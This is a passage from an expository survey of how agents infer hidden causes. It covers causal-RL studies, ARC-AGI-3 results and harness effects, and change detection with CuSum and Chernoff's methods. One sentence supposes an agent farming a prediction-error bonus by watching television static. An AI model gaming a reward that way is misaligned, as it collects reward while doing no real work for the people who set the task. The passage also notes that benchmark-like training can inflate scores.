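Here $do$ marks an intervention. The result is also 0.5 when the robot switches the lamp off, so the lamp has no effect on the door. In general, if $h$ is the hidden cause,

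$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid x), \qquad P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h).$$

The value of $x$ is evidence about $h$ only when the robot observes it rather than sets it. The robot needs few trials to see the difference. If switching on the lamp gave an 82% chance of an open door, the robot would find the door open ten or fewer times in only about one of every 900 sets of 20 trials.

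The robot can also wedge the door open or shut at random. If this doesn't affect the lamp either, then neither causes the other, even though the two are correlated when the robot leaves them alone. Unless the robot's records are a biased sample, something else must affect both. The robot has then discovered that an unknown cause exists, but not that it is a generator.

An agent doesn't need to intervene if it can see the confounder. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, use the example of exercise and heart health, which both depend on age. Someone who knows everyone's age can estimate the effect of exercise by comparing people of the same age and then averaging over the ages. When the confounder is hidden, intervening is the only way to measure the effect in many causal structures.

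*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for an action to count as an intervention in this sense. The action must not depend on the variables under study, must change its target directly, and must affect later variables only through that target. If the robot switched on the lamp only when it heard the generator humming, it would find the door open 90% of the time and might conclude that the lamp opens it.

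### Learning to experiment from reward

Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to reason about causes through meta-learning, with no built-in notion of cause. Each episode used a new network of five variables. An arrow from one variable to another meant that the first one's value was added to or subtracted from the second's, along with a little noise. One variable with no causes of its own was always hidden, and in some networks it was a confounder.

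The agent had four steps to gather information, followed by a quiz in which the environment set one visible variable to −5 and the agent picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earned −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earned 0. To earn more, the agent had to work out which variables would rise. The tests used 408 networks with structures absent from training.

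In the observational condition, agents could choose a variable and see a case in which it happened to equal 5, like a doctor asking for the records of patients who exercise a lot. They scored higher than is possible for a reasoner that knows every correlation exactly but treats correlations as effects. This advantage appeared only when the quiz variable had causes of its own, which is when observing a variable and setting it give different predictions.

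In the interventional condition, the agent set variables to 5 itself. Across all the networks, it earned only slightly more than the observational agent, and the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). But it did clearly better when the hidden variable confounded the quiz variable with others, where observation fails in theory. Agents that chose their own interventions also outperformed agents that intervened at random.

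In the counterfactual condition, the quiz question was what would have happened at the previous step if the environment had set a different variable to −5. The answer depends on the noise in that step. Suppose two variables would both average 0, but the noise pushed one up by 0.1 and the other down by 0.1. An agent that has worked out the noise from what it saw will pick the first. Agents trained in this condition beat the interventional agents in ties like this but did no better elsewhere.

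The agents' reward in the confounded networks is the evidence that they took the hidden variable into account. Dasgupta and colleagues did not look for a representation of that variable in the agents' memory. The agents also did not have to discover that hidden variables exist, because every training network contained exactly one. They learned to allow for a familiar kind of hidden cause, which is closer to estimating an unknown mass than to discovering a fungus.

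### Rewarding an agent for breaking its model

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, start from an explicit causal model and reward the agent for finding its errors. They define the correct causal graph as

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G),$$

where $L_\pi(G)$ is the model's squared prediction error on data that policy π collects. The best graph is the one with the smallest error under whichever policy is worst for it. Nobody can try every policy, so the method approximates this with a loop:

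1. The agent acts at random, and a linear model learns to predict the next value of each variable from the current values. Large weights in the model become arrows in the graph.
2. The agent trains on a new reward for exposing errors. The simplest version pays it the model's prediction error. Another version picks one arrow, such as "keys raise health", and pays the agent for having many keys and low health at the same time.
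3. The model is fitted again to the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

The test was a small grid game. The player's health falls at every step, food restores it, and keys open chests that give a reward. In two of the three layouts, the player usually has a key by the time it reaches the food. The food sensor also sometimes shows food in empty squares. A model that learns from ordinary play therefore predicts health best by relying partly on keys. To expose this mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without holding a key.

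In the third layout, which placed everything at random, random actions were enough to find the correct graph. In the other two, agents that acted randomly or trained on the game's own reward almost never found it. Agents with an intervention reward found it more often, and in the larger of these layouts the correct graph never appeared without interventions. Rewarding agents for prediction error worked best. The rewards for testing a particular arrow or variable worked quickly once the method had picked the right one, but worked less well as the number of variables grew.

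Volodin and colleagues could tell when the agent had succeeded by comparing its learned graph with the true one, which they knew because they had built the game. Food was already on the hand-written list of variables, so the agent corrected a link between known variables and did not add a new variable. The most successful reward was a prediction-error bonus, which an agent could keep getting by watching static on a television.

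### Finding properties that nobody listed

An agent can sometimes find a property that nobody has listed by doing the same thing to many objects and comparing the results. Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Curiosity*, gave a simulated three-fingered robot blocks that differed in mass, size and shape, without telling it about these properties. The robot tries one sequence of actions $a$ on every block and records the movements $O(a)$. It looks for the sequence that minimises

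$$L(O(a)\mid M),$$

the length of the shortest description of the movements under a model $M$ that sorts them into two groups. The description is short when the movements form two tight, separate clusters.

This method favours actions whose results depend on a single property. How far a block slides when pushed depends on its mass, its shape and the friction beneath it, so the results are spread out, but whether it leaves the ground when lifted depends mainly on its mass, so the results split into two groups. Once the robot has split the blocks by one property, it looks for another action sequence that splits each group again, so three properties produce eight groups.

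The robot learned to grasp and lift blocks, which separated heavy from light, and to push them gently, which made spheres roll but not cubes. Sontakke and colleagues checked the resulting groups against the properties they had set. They then gave the group labels to a second agent, which had to place and stack blocks with new masses and sizes. It did much better than an agent trained on the same blocks without labels. This shows that the labels carry useful information. It doesn't show that causal curiosity is better than other ways of probing, because the comparison agent had no probe results.

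The method always sorts environments into two groups, so a property with three important values would need more than one split. It also finds only properties that vary between the training environments. If every training block had the same friction, no sequence of actions could sort the blocks by friction, and the robot would have no label for it if it later encountered a slippery block.

Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, asked whether an agent could work out how many hidden properties a set of objects had. The agent was given 27 objects, which it knew only by number. Each had one of three masses, one of three charges and one of three sizes. The agent could run six experiments, two for each property. For example, the results of hitting an object and of weighing it both depended on its mass. In each round, the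 agent received an object, chose an experiment and predicted which of three results it would give. It rewarded itself if it was right, and a "boredom" rule made it move on from experiments it had mastered.

In the agents' memory, every prediction passed through one of nine intermediate labels, which had no meaning at first. Correct predictions strengthened the connections that led to them. After five million rounds, the agents were right at least 90% of the time, and the labels had come to represent values such as "heavy" or "negatively charged". An agent without the labels learned far faster, in about 10,000 rounds, but only by memorising all 162 pairs of object and experiment.

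Ried and colleagues counted the hidden properties by checking which experiments relied on the same labels, and got 3.00 ± 0.32 across 20 agents. They also left one pair of object and experiment out of the training and tested the agents on it. Agents with labels were right 69 ± 25% of the time, compared with one third for guessing. For example, if an agent has learned that object 14 barely moves when hit, the label it uses for that prediction also predicts a high reading on the scales.

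The agents had some help in finding three properties, because Ried and colleagues supplied nine labels, the number needed for three properties with three values each. In preliminary tests, fewer labels made it much harder to form the right groups, while extra labels slowed learning only a little, so a designer who didn't know how many were needed could choose a high number. The experiments were also unusually simple. Every result was certain and depended on only one property, and every property affected two experiments. If a property affected only one experiment, the agent couldn't distinguish it from that experiment's result.

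### Adding a variable when predictions fail

Ried's agents started with spare labels that had no meaning yet. An agent can also start without any and add a hidden variable when its model fails. In *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables*, De los Riscos and Corbacho (2024) simulated a robot that had learned to reach a target in an open space, then put a fence in its way. The robot could see the target through the gaps between the fence's spikes but was too wide to fit through them.

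The robot measures how surprising each result is with

$$C=\frac{\left|-\ln p-H\right|}{\sqrt V},$$

where $p$ is the probability its model gave to what happened, and $H$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of $-\ln p$ under the model. Suppose the model gives a 95% chance that a step forward will bring the target closer and a 5% chance that the distance will stay the same. The surprise is about 0.2 if the target gets closer and 4.4 if it doesn't.

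If a result is both surprising and worse than expected, the robot infers that there may be a hidden cause. It checks which observations were also surprising, in this case the distance to the target and the touch sensor reading. It adds a hidden variable with two values, on and off, and links it to those observations. It then alternates between estimating when the variable was on and estimating its effect, until the estimates stop changing.

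Before the hidden variable was added to its model, the robot kept walking into the fence. Afterwards, it stepped aside and went round. When the robot was touching the fence, the new model gave a 70% chance that it would still be touching it after the next step if the hidden variable was on, and 33% if it was off. The robot's surprise about touch and distance also fell. These results are the evidence that the new variable represented the fence.

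The difficult step is deciding whether a surprise comes from a missing variable or from chance or sensor noise. In the example above, the distance would stay the same in one step out of 20 even if the model were perfect, with a surprise of 4.4 each time. De los Riscos and Corbacho assume that the existing probabilities are accurate, so they attribute a large surprise to a hidden cause. They report that this assumption causes problems with more realistic robots, whose noisy sensors can produce surprises when nothing is hidden. A safer rule would require the surprise to recur under the same conditions, which the robot could test by deliberately going back. They were still developing that kind of exploration, and in the published version the robot learns about the fence as a by-product of bumping into it.

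The robot's designers also helped it by fixing the number of hidden variables at one, giving that variable two possible values and choosing the pattern of links. They tested the method only on this example and did not compare it with other methods.

An agent that correctly infers a new variable may still not know which actions would help. The farming agent might infer that some unnamed cause spoils the crop in hot years, but it still wouldn't know that it could spray fungicide. Innes and colleagues therefore let their agent learn from an expert as well as from experience. The expert can mention variables and actions that the agent's model lacks. The agent then makes the smallest change to its model that fits all the evidence, including what the expert said. It can't check whether earlier crops had the fungus, so it treats those values as missing.

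In simulations on randomly generated problems, this agent learned the best policy even when it started unaware of variables that the policy depended on. However, the expert knew the whole problem and always gave honest and relevant advice. Each problem involved a single decision, so the agent could not use one choice to inform the next.

### How many possibilities should an agent consider?

All of these agents succeeded within a small set of possibilities that suited the task. Their results show that an agent can learn to run useful experiments, correct a false link and fill an empty slot in its model. The results are much weaker evidence that an agent could find an unfamiliar kind of cause in a large environment, because the number of possible explanations grows extremely fast with the number of variables. There are 25 ways to connect three variables with arrows that never form a loop, 543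 to connect four, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ to connect ten.

In *CORE*, Sauter, Botteghi and colleagues (2024) trained agents on causal networks of up to ten variables. At each step, an agent chose a variable to set and an arrow to add or remove, earning 1 point for each correct arrow it added and losing 1 for each wrong one. The agents learned to reconstruct networks they had never seen, but the networks contained no hidden confounders, and calculating the training reward required knowing the true arrows. A single hidden confounder could affect any of 1,013 combinations of two or more of ten visible variables, and the agent would have to consider these as well as the arrows between visible variables.

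Yiu and colleagues suggest narrowing the search to relationships the agent can control by rewarding empowerment, the mutual information between the agent's actions and their outcomes. In the building with the generator, switching the lamp on or off at random gives 0 bits of information about the door. A switch that controlled the generator would give 0.53 bits, so the agent would have a reason to look for one. Random noise gives no reward, because no action controls it. The drawback is that the agent can't control some important causes either, such as the weather. Yiu and colleagues argue that gaining empowerment and learning causes support each other, but they note that the mathematics of the two has not yet been unified.

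Children seem to search more widely. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 four- and five-year-olds a virtual machine that lit up when the right blocks were on it. One version lit up with either of two blocks, and the other only with both. Some children first saw demonstrations of both rules, and others saw demonstrations that fitted many rules. All then explored a new machine with three blocks for as long as they liked.

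Kosoy and colleagues compared the children with two ideal-observer models, which were calculated strategies rather than trained reinforcement learning agents. One chose the test with the largest expected information gain, and the other minimized the number of tests it expected to need. Both were limited to 11 possible ways the machine could work, and they needed between 3.5 and 4 tests on average to find the right one. The children ran about 9 to 15 tests, depending on the group, and often stopped without enough evidence to determine how the machine worked. Of the children who had seen both rules, 71% gathered enough evidence, compared with 32% of the others.

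The children were inefficient by the models' standard. But about two thirds of them tried the same blocks in a different order. Three blocks give seven combinations, or 15 if order matters. Some children also repeated a test that had already worked, as if to check whether the machine was random. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were testing a wider range of rules. They base this partly on their interpretation of individual children's moves, though, and some of the repetition may have been play or forgetfulness.

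A wider search takes longer, but it can find things that the models leave out. If the order of the blocks did matter, an agent using either model would never test it on purpose. At best, the agent might happen to get a result that all 11 possibilities rule out, which would show that the list was incomplete. An agent whose model allowed for random failures wouldn't get even that warning, because it could attribute the result to chance.

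It is not obvious how to train an agent to search as widely as the children did. Kosoy and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for lighting the machine would put all the blocks on it. They expect an agent rewarded for identifying the right blocks to behave like their ideal models. Training on more kinds of rules, such as rules involving order or chance, might help, but they don't know which rules to include or how to keep the list from being specific to one task. One alternative is to use language-model agents that write programs to explain an environment, since a program can introduce a variable that nobody specified in advance.

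## How well do language-model agents probe unfamiliar environments?

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in steps through tools or an interface and reads the results. It starts with broad knowledge of how games, machines and software tend to work, so it can propose explanations that no designer listed. During 2026, the strongest agents went from failing almost completely at unfamiliar games to solving them in fewer moves than a typical human player. Their results still depend heavily on whether the surrounding software preserves their earlier reasoning.

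### Games without instructions

The clearest evidence comes from 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how agents explore (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens between moves, so the player can think for as long as it likes.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning, so both the rules and the goal are hidden variables. Language models get little more instruction than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The games use only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures that pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go".

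Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the mechanics the player has met so far. Random play sometimes wins the tutorial, as in one game where it does so once in 355 tries. The foundation generally set a limit of one random win in 10,000 tries, and it also checked that a million random steps would not beat any later level.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed every level on first contact. It dropped games that didn't meet this standard. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

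### What a probe costs

The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If a strong but not exceptional human needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human. An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

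Every probe counts as an action, but thinking does not. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions. An agent that makes five probes and then solves the level in 20 moves uses 25 actions and scores 64%. If it skips the probes, follows a wrong guess and needs 40 actions, it scores 25%.

Probing early is especially worthwhile because later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. An agent that uses 20 actions on the first level, instead of the human number of 10, loses 5 percentage points of its game score. If what it learns then lets it finish the last level in the human number of 20 actions instead of 30, it gains 18.5 points.

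The agents don't make this calculation, since nobody tells them how the scoring works. The score also can't separate good probing from good planning or a lucky first guess, because it counts all actions together.

### From below 1% to almost 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models all scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%.

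By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It translated the puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. The ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan.

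OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it scored 62.7% on the private games with the standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with another one. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, sends the model's actions to the game and controls what the model can remember.

With the second harness and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This comparison is fairly demanding because the human median for each level includes only people who completed it. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. It had expected AI agents to need many more exploratory actions than people, even when they succeeded.

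### What the agent keeps between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had identified the likely cause of such gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and the standard harness deleted that reasoning afterwards, leaving the model with only its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

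A full screen has 4,096 squares, so 175,000 characters can hold at most 42 screens. An agent learns what a key does by comparing the screens before and after pressing it. If the harness drops those screens and the agent hasn't written down what the key does, it has to press the key again.

An agent whose reasoning is deleted has to work out the game again at every move. It can recover its belief from a complete history, but some of that work can become impossible if the history is deleted too.

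OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the model's private reasoning and summarised a long record instead of cutting off the beginning (OpenAI calls this compaction). With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

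OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score. The 38.3% also isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the public games are easier than the private ones. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reports, that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But when it later tested Astra with both kinds of harness, it found an even larger difference in percentage points:

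| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and games are the same in both columns, so Astra was able to find the rules, but with the standard harness it often failed to build on what it had found. More reasoning per move made up for some of the loss. When Astra could keep its reasoning, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Keeping the reasoning was also cheaper, at about $17,300 for the full test at the maximum setting, compared with $26,100 for the standard harness.

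Surprisingly, the table shows that with the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. The reason may be that a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

The gap reflects more than memory for hidden variables, because an agent that loses its reasoning also loses unfinished plans, and the second harness manages long records differently. ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning, so outsiders can't check which hypotheses Astra considered or which moves it intended as probes.

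ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, while the other tests how well the model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. The second score is the better guide to what a deployed agent can discover, provided the agent uses the same features.

### The latest scores

By late November, several models scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The page doesn't label the harness behind each score, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives separate figures by harness for some models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

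The games can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models when the models keep their reasoning, but they still can under the standard harness. Even under that harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months.

Many smaller or cheaper models remain far behind. Their scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test from the same foundation, suggest that they are worse at gathering evidence than at interpreting it. That test gives the solver examples of a pattern to apply to a new case, so it requires no probing.

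| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (examples supplied) | ARC-AGI-3 (player must explore) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Probing is only one possible reason for the difference, because the games also require memory and long plans, and their scoring heavily penalizes wasted moves. Still, a model's ability to infer a rule from given examples is a poor predictor of how well it will do when it has to produce the examples itself.

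### Notes, programs and records of failed ideas

One remedy for agents that lose what they learn is to help them store it. Astra developed its own shorthand for its notes. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also recorded where the controls were, what they did and which way its character was facing. Such notes serve as a written belief, although they usually contain the agent's best explanation rather than a probability for each alternative.

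An agent can record more in a program than in notes, and it can test the program. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to compare the predictions with what happened on the screen. As with the simulated robot and the fence, a wrong prediction shows that the model of the game needs changing, but Astra could decide for itself what to add.

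Results from PRO-LONG measure the model and its tools together. The human testers had no code or notepad, so the results can't show that Astra explores better than people do.

Storing knowledge in files can also make a weaker model useful. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and compressed the model to run on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests each hypothesis about a game's rules with a short batch of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files that remain available when its working memory fills up. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

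Keeping the rejected hypotheses matters because an agent that remembers only its successes may retest a wrong idea. When an agent batches its actions, for example by pressing four keys before looking closely at the results, it may not know which key opened a door. Short batches limit this confusion.

Frieder's agent had no learned exploration policy and did not train on the test games, so it had to work out each game's rules while playing. However, one of the selected entries switched to weights trained with reinforcement learning after six hours, and the system combined many other improvements. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score, so we can't tell from the score how much the hypothesis files contributed.

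Another approach gives the model a complete record of what it saw and did, which it searches with code. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's first prize for a paper with this method. The agent doesn't have to decide in advance which observations will matter. If it hypothesizes that a door opens only after two switches are pressed, it can look for earlier moments when it pressed both, and may be able to test the idea without taking another action.

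Hand-written strategies have a less reliable record. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The improvement shows that the model could read the screen and control the game well enough to win, but a strategy that works very well in one game may be useless in another.

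Several other designs target different steps in the process:

- *Look Before You Leap* gives the agent a period of free exploration before the task. This resembles DREAM's exploration episode and should help most when an agent would otherwise rush into the task.
- *Schema* has the agent write a program of its environment and test it, much as Astra did in the maze game.
- *TTExplore* gives reasoning to a separate role, so that the part of the system choosing the next action doesn't also have to work out what the results mean.
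- *Lazy Agents* trains models on exact beliefs. A designer can calculate these with Bayes' rule when the environment's possible rules and their probabilities are known, which is possible in a constructed game but rarely elsewhere.

These remedies can't substitute for one another because each addresses a different problem. More time to explore can help an agent that hasn't tried the revealing action, better memory can help one that forgets its results, and training on exact beliefs can help one that draws the wrong conclusion from a good probe. However, that training leaves the agent dependent on the set of possibilities its designers chose.

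### Measuring a control on a screen

Games with unknown rules test many abilities at once. LatentGUIWorld, the set of screen tasks that Lu and colleagues published in October 2026, isolates the smaller problem of finding out how a control behaves, as in the picture-straightening task.

Training raised the score on egocentric dragging, which uses a first-person view, from 41.3% to 92.0%. It helped much less with rotation, where two scores were still only 27.3% and 11.3%.

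An agent that makes a sensible probe can still fail at rotation by misreading the angle or miscalculating the rest of the movement. A low final score doesn't prove that an agent failed to probe, so a designer would need to check the intermediate steps before deciding what to fix.

### Finding something and not using it

An agent can also come across a solution and not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* tested this by planting solutions in the environments of existing benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, they came across the planted solutions in 79 to 81% of runs but acted on them in only 37 to 50%.

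These language-model agents in effect read the sign that names the safe door and then chose a door without regard to it, whereas a posterior-sampling agent never reads the sign. Rewarding the language-model agents for information gain could make the problem worse, since they might collect even more facts that they don't use.

The gap may overstate the problem. Using a complete solution can look like cheating, so a model that finds one might leave it alone, as most developers would want. A fairer test of curiosity would plant information the agent is clearly allowed to use, such as a note that a command has been renamed.

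Results like these also go out of date quickly, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows, so they shouldn't be taken as limits on the strongest current models. But high scores in the games don't show that the problem is solved, because a player in ARC-AGI-3 knows there are hidden rules to find and has no other task. An agent repairing a program already has a plan, and has to notice that an unexpected file is a reason to change it.

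### How far the game results carry over

The games are unusually easy to experiment in. They are deterministic, so one test can show what an action does, whereas the agent listening for the tiger needed several reports. Many mistakes set the agent back only a few moves, and some games let the player undo them. The tutorial level introduces the main mechanics, and every game has a goal that at least two people found. ARC Prize says that the format is tightly bounded and doesn't represent the complexity of the real world.

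Familiarity with the format could also help. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers can generate many puzzles similar to a public test and train models on them, so that the models have less to work out during the test. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. In one check, a Gemini 3 model correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours without being told what the numbers meant.

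To make this harder, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. A model can't have memorised the solutions to games it has never seen, but it may still have learned general habits that suit this kind of game, such as trying each key once and watching what moves. Those habits are real probing skills, but an agent with them may do much worse where a test takes days, the results are noisy or a wrong action can't be undone.

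## How can an agent notice that its environment has changed since training?

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same, so a player that has learned what a key does can rely on that until the end. But a deployed agent's environment can change, usually without any announcement. Motors wear out, website buttons move and customers change their habits. An agent can notice some of these changes by comparing what it expected with what happened. Other changes affect only actions it no longer takes, and it can find those changes only by trying the actions again.

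### What can change

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* splits each step of interaction into five parts, and any of them can change:

- Starting states: a delivery robot begins its rounds at a new depot.
- Observations: a camera loses resolution, or someone mounts it the wrong way round.
- Execution of actions: engineers compress the agent's network to fit cheaper hardware, and it then acts differently in the same situation.
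- Dynamics: the same push moves a box further because the floor is wet.
- Rewards: the operator starts to penalise late deliveries. (A change in what the reward refers to, and not just in its size, needs tests of its own.)

The environment may change between training and deployment, during deployment, or both. Its dynamics have changed if, for example, obstacles that used to shift by one square at every step start to shift by two. The one-square shifts themselves aren't a change in dynamics, because they all follow the same rule. Unfamiliar data don't prove a change either, because an agent that improves its policy will visit new places under the old rules.

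Two changes can also hide each other. Suppose an agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera mirrors the picture. The agent sees "left" in 70% of its first observations in both cases, so it can't detect the changes by counting them. It can detect the mirroring by moving, because a step to the left now looks like a step to the right.

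### Learning after deployment

Many designers train an agent, freeze it and retrain it when its performance falls. *Position* argues that an agent should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal after deployment and its environment is too complex to master in advance. One reason is that the agent's actions can change the environment, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. A frozen policy is fine for a game like checkers, which researchers have solved.

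Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions and update the model in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. They reported that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The ride company Lyft let its system for matching drivers to passengers learn from live results, and credited it with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive experiments before the global launch. These cases show that continual learning can work commercially, but the reported figures don't separate its benefit from other improvements.

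How fast such an agent adapts depends on how much weight it gives old data. Suppose an action succeeded in 40% of 1,000 trials and now succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that averages all its results needs about 667 more trials before its estimate passes 60%, while one that averages only the last 100 results needs about 40.

*Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* (Kummerfeld and Danks, 2013) proves that this trade-off is general. The paper is about scientists, but the mathematics applies to any learner. In the paper, a method is consistent if it converges on the right answer when the world stays the same. It is diligent if, after a change, it has a chance of finding the new answer within a fixed amount of new data, however much old data it holds. No statistical estimator can be both, except in special cases such as environments without noise. The full average is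 consistent but not diligent. The 100-result average is diligent but not consistent, because its estimate keeps fluctuating by about 5 percentage points even when nothing has changed.

### Passive detection

A change detector lets an agent use all its old data until there is good reason to drop them. In passive detection, the agent compares its predictions with the outcomes while doing its task, and signals a change when it has enough evidence against the old rule.

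The standard method is CuSum, short for cumulative sum. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of result $x$ under the old rule and $f_1(x)$ its probability under the suspected new one. After each result, the agent updates a running total:

$$C_n = \max(C_{n-1},0) + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}.$$

The total rises when a result fits the new rule better than the old one and falls when the old rule fits better. The formula resets any negative total to zero before adding the next result, so a long period without change can't delay a later alarm by pushing the total far below zero.

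The agent raises an alarm when $C_n$ reaches a threshold. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a threshold of $\ln\gamma$, a false alarm takes at least γ observations on average. For γ = 1,000, the threshold is 6.9. If an action used to succeed 40% of the time and might now succeed 90% of the time, each success adds 0.81 to $C_n$ and each failure subtracts 1.79. Nine successes in a row trigger the alarm, and one failure cancels slightly more than two successes.

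An agent can rely on passive detection, without running experiments, when every change that matters shows up in its ordinary results. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that, when properly tuned, leaves only random noise in the output. The changes the paper considers put the controller out of tune, which raises the output above the noise level and makes them detectable. The controller can wait to experiment until it has detected a change and needs to learn the new settings.

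### What passive detection misses

If the agent's usual actions give the same results before and after a change, as with the broken spare actuator, then $f_1(x) = f_0(x)$ for everything it sees. Each observation adds $\log 1 = 0$ to the running total, so the total doesn't change.

An agent that has learned well is more likely to miss a change, because once it has found the best action it has little reason to take any other. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.4. The agent learns this and pulls only A from then on. If B's probability later rises to 0.9, the agent doesn't notice, because its results from A stay the same. Continual learning doesn't help, since the agent only learns more about A.

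### How many probes does it take?

The statistician Herman Chernoff worked out how the choice of experiment affects the amount of data needed. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, describes an experimenter who pays a small cost for each observation and wants to decide between hypotheses. Applied to a possible change, the result is that the number of trials needed is about

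$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D_a}, \qquad D_a = \sum_x f_1(x\mid a)\ln\frac{f_1(x\mid a)}{f_0(x\mid a)},$$

where α is the false-alarm rate and $a$ is the action. $D_a$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that each trial of $a$ adds to the evidence for the new rule if that rule is true. An action with twice the divergence needs half as many trials. If the divergence is zero, no number of trials is enough. Being stricter about false alarms is fairly cheap by comparison. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 only doubles the number of trials.

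Under Chernoff's rule for choosing experiments, the experimenter finds the hypothesis that best fits the data so far, then runs the experiment that best separates it from the rival hardest to rule out. The experimenter repeats this until the remaining risk of a wrong decision costs about as much as another observation. As the cost of each observation falls, the total cost of this procedure approaches the lowest possible. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) calls this property asymptotic optimality.

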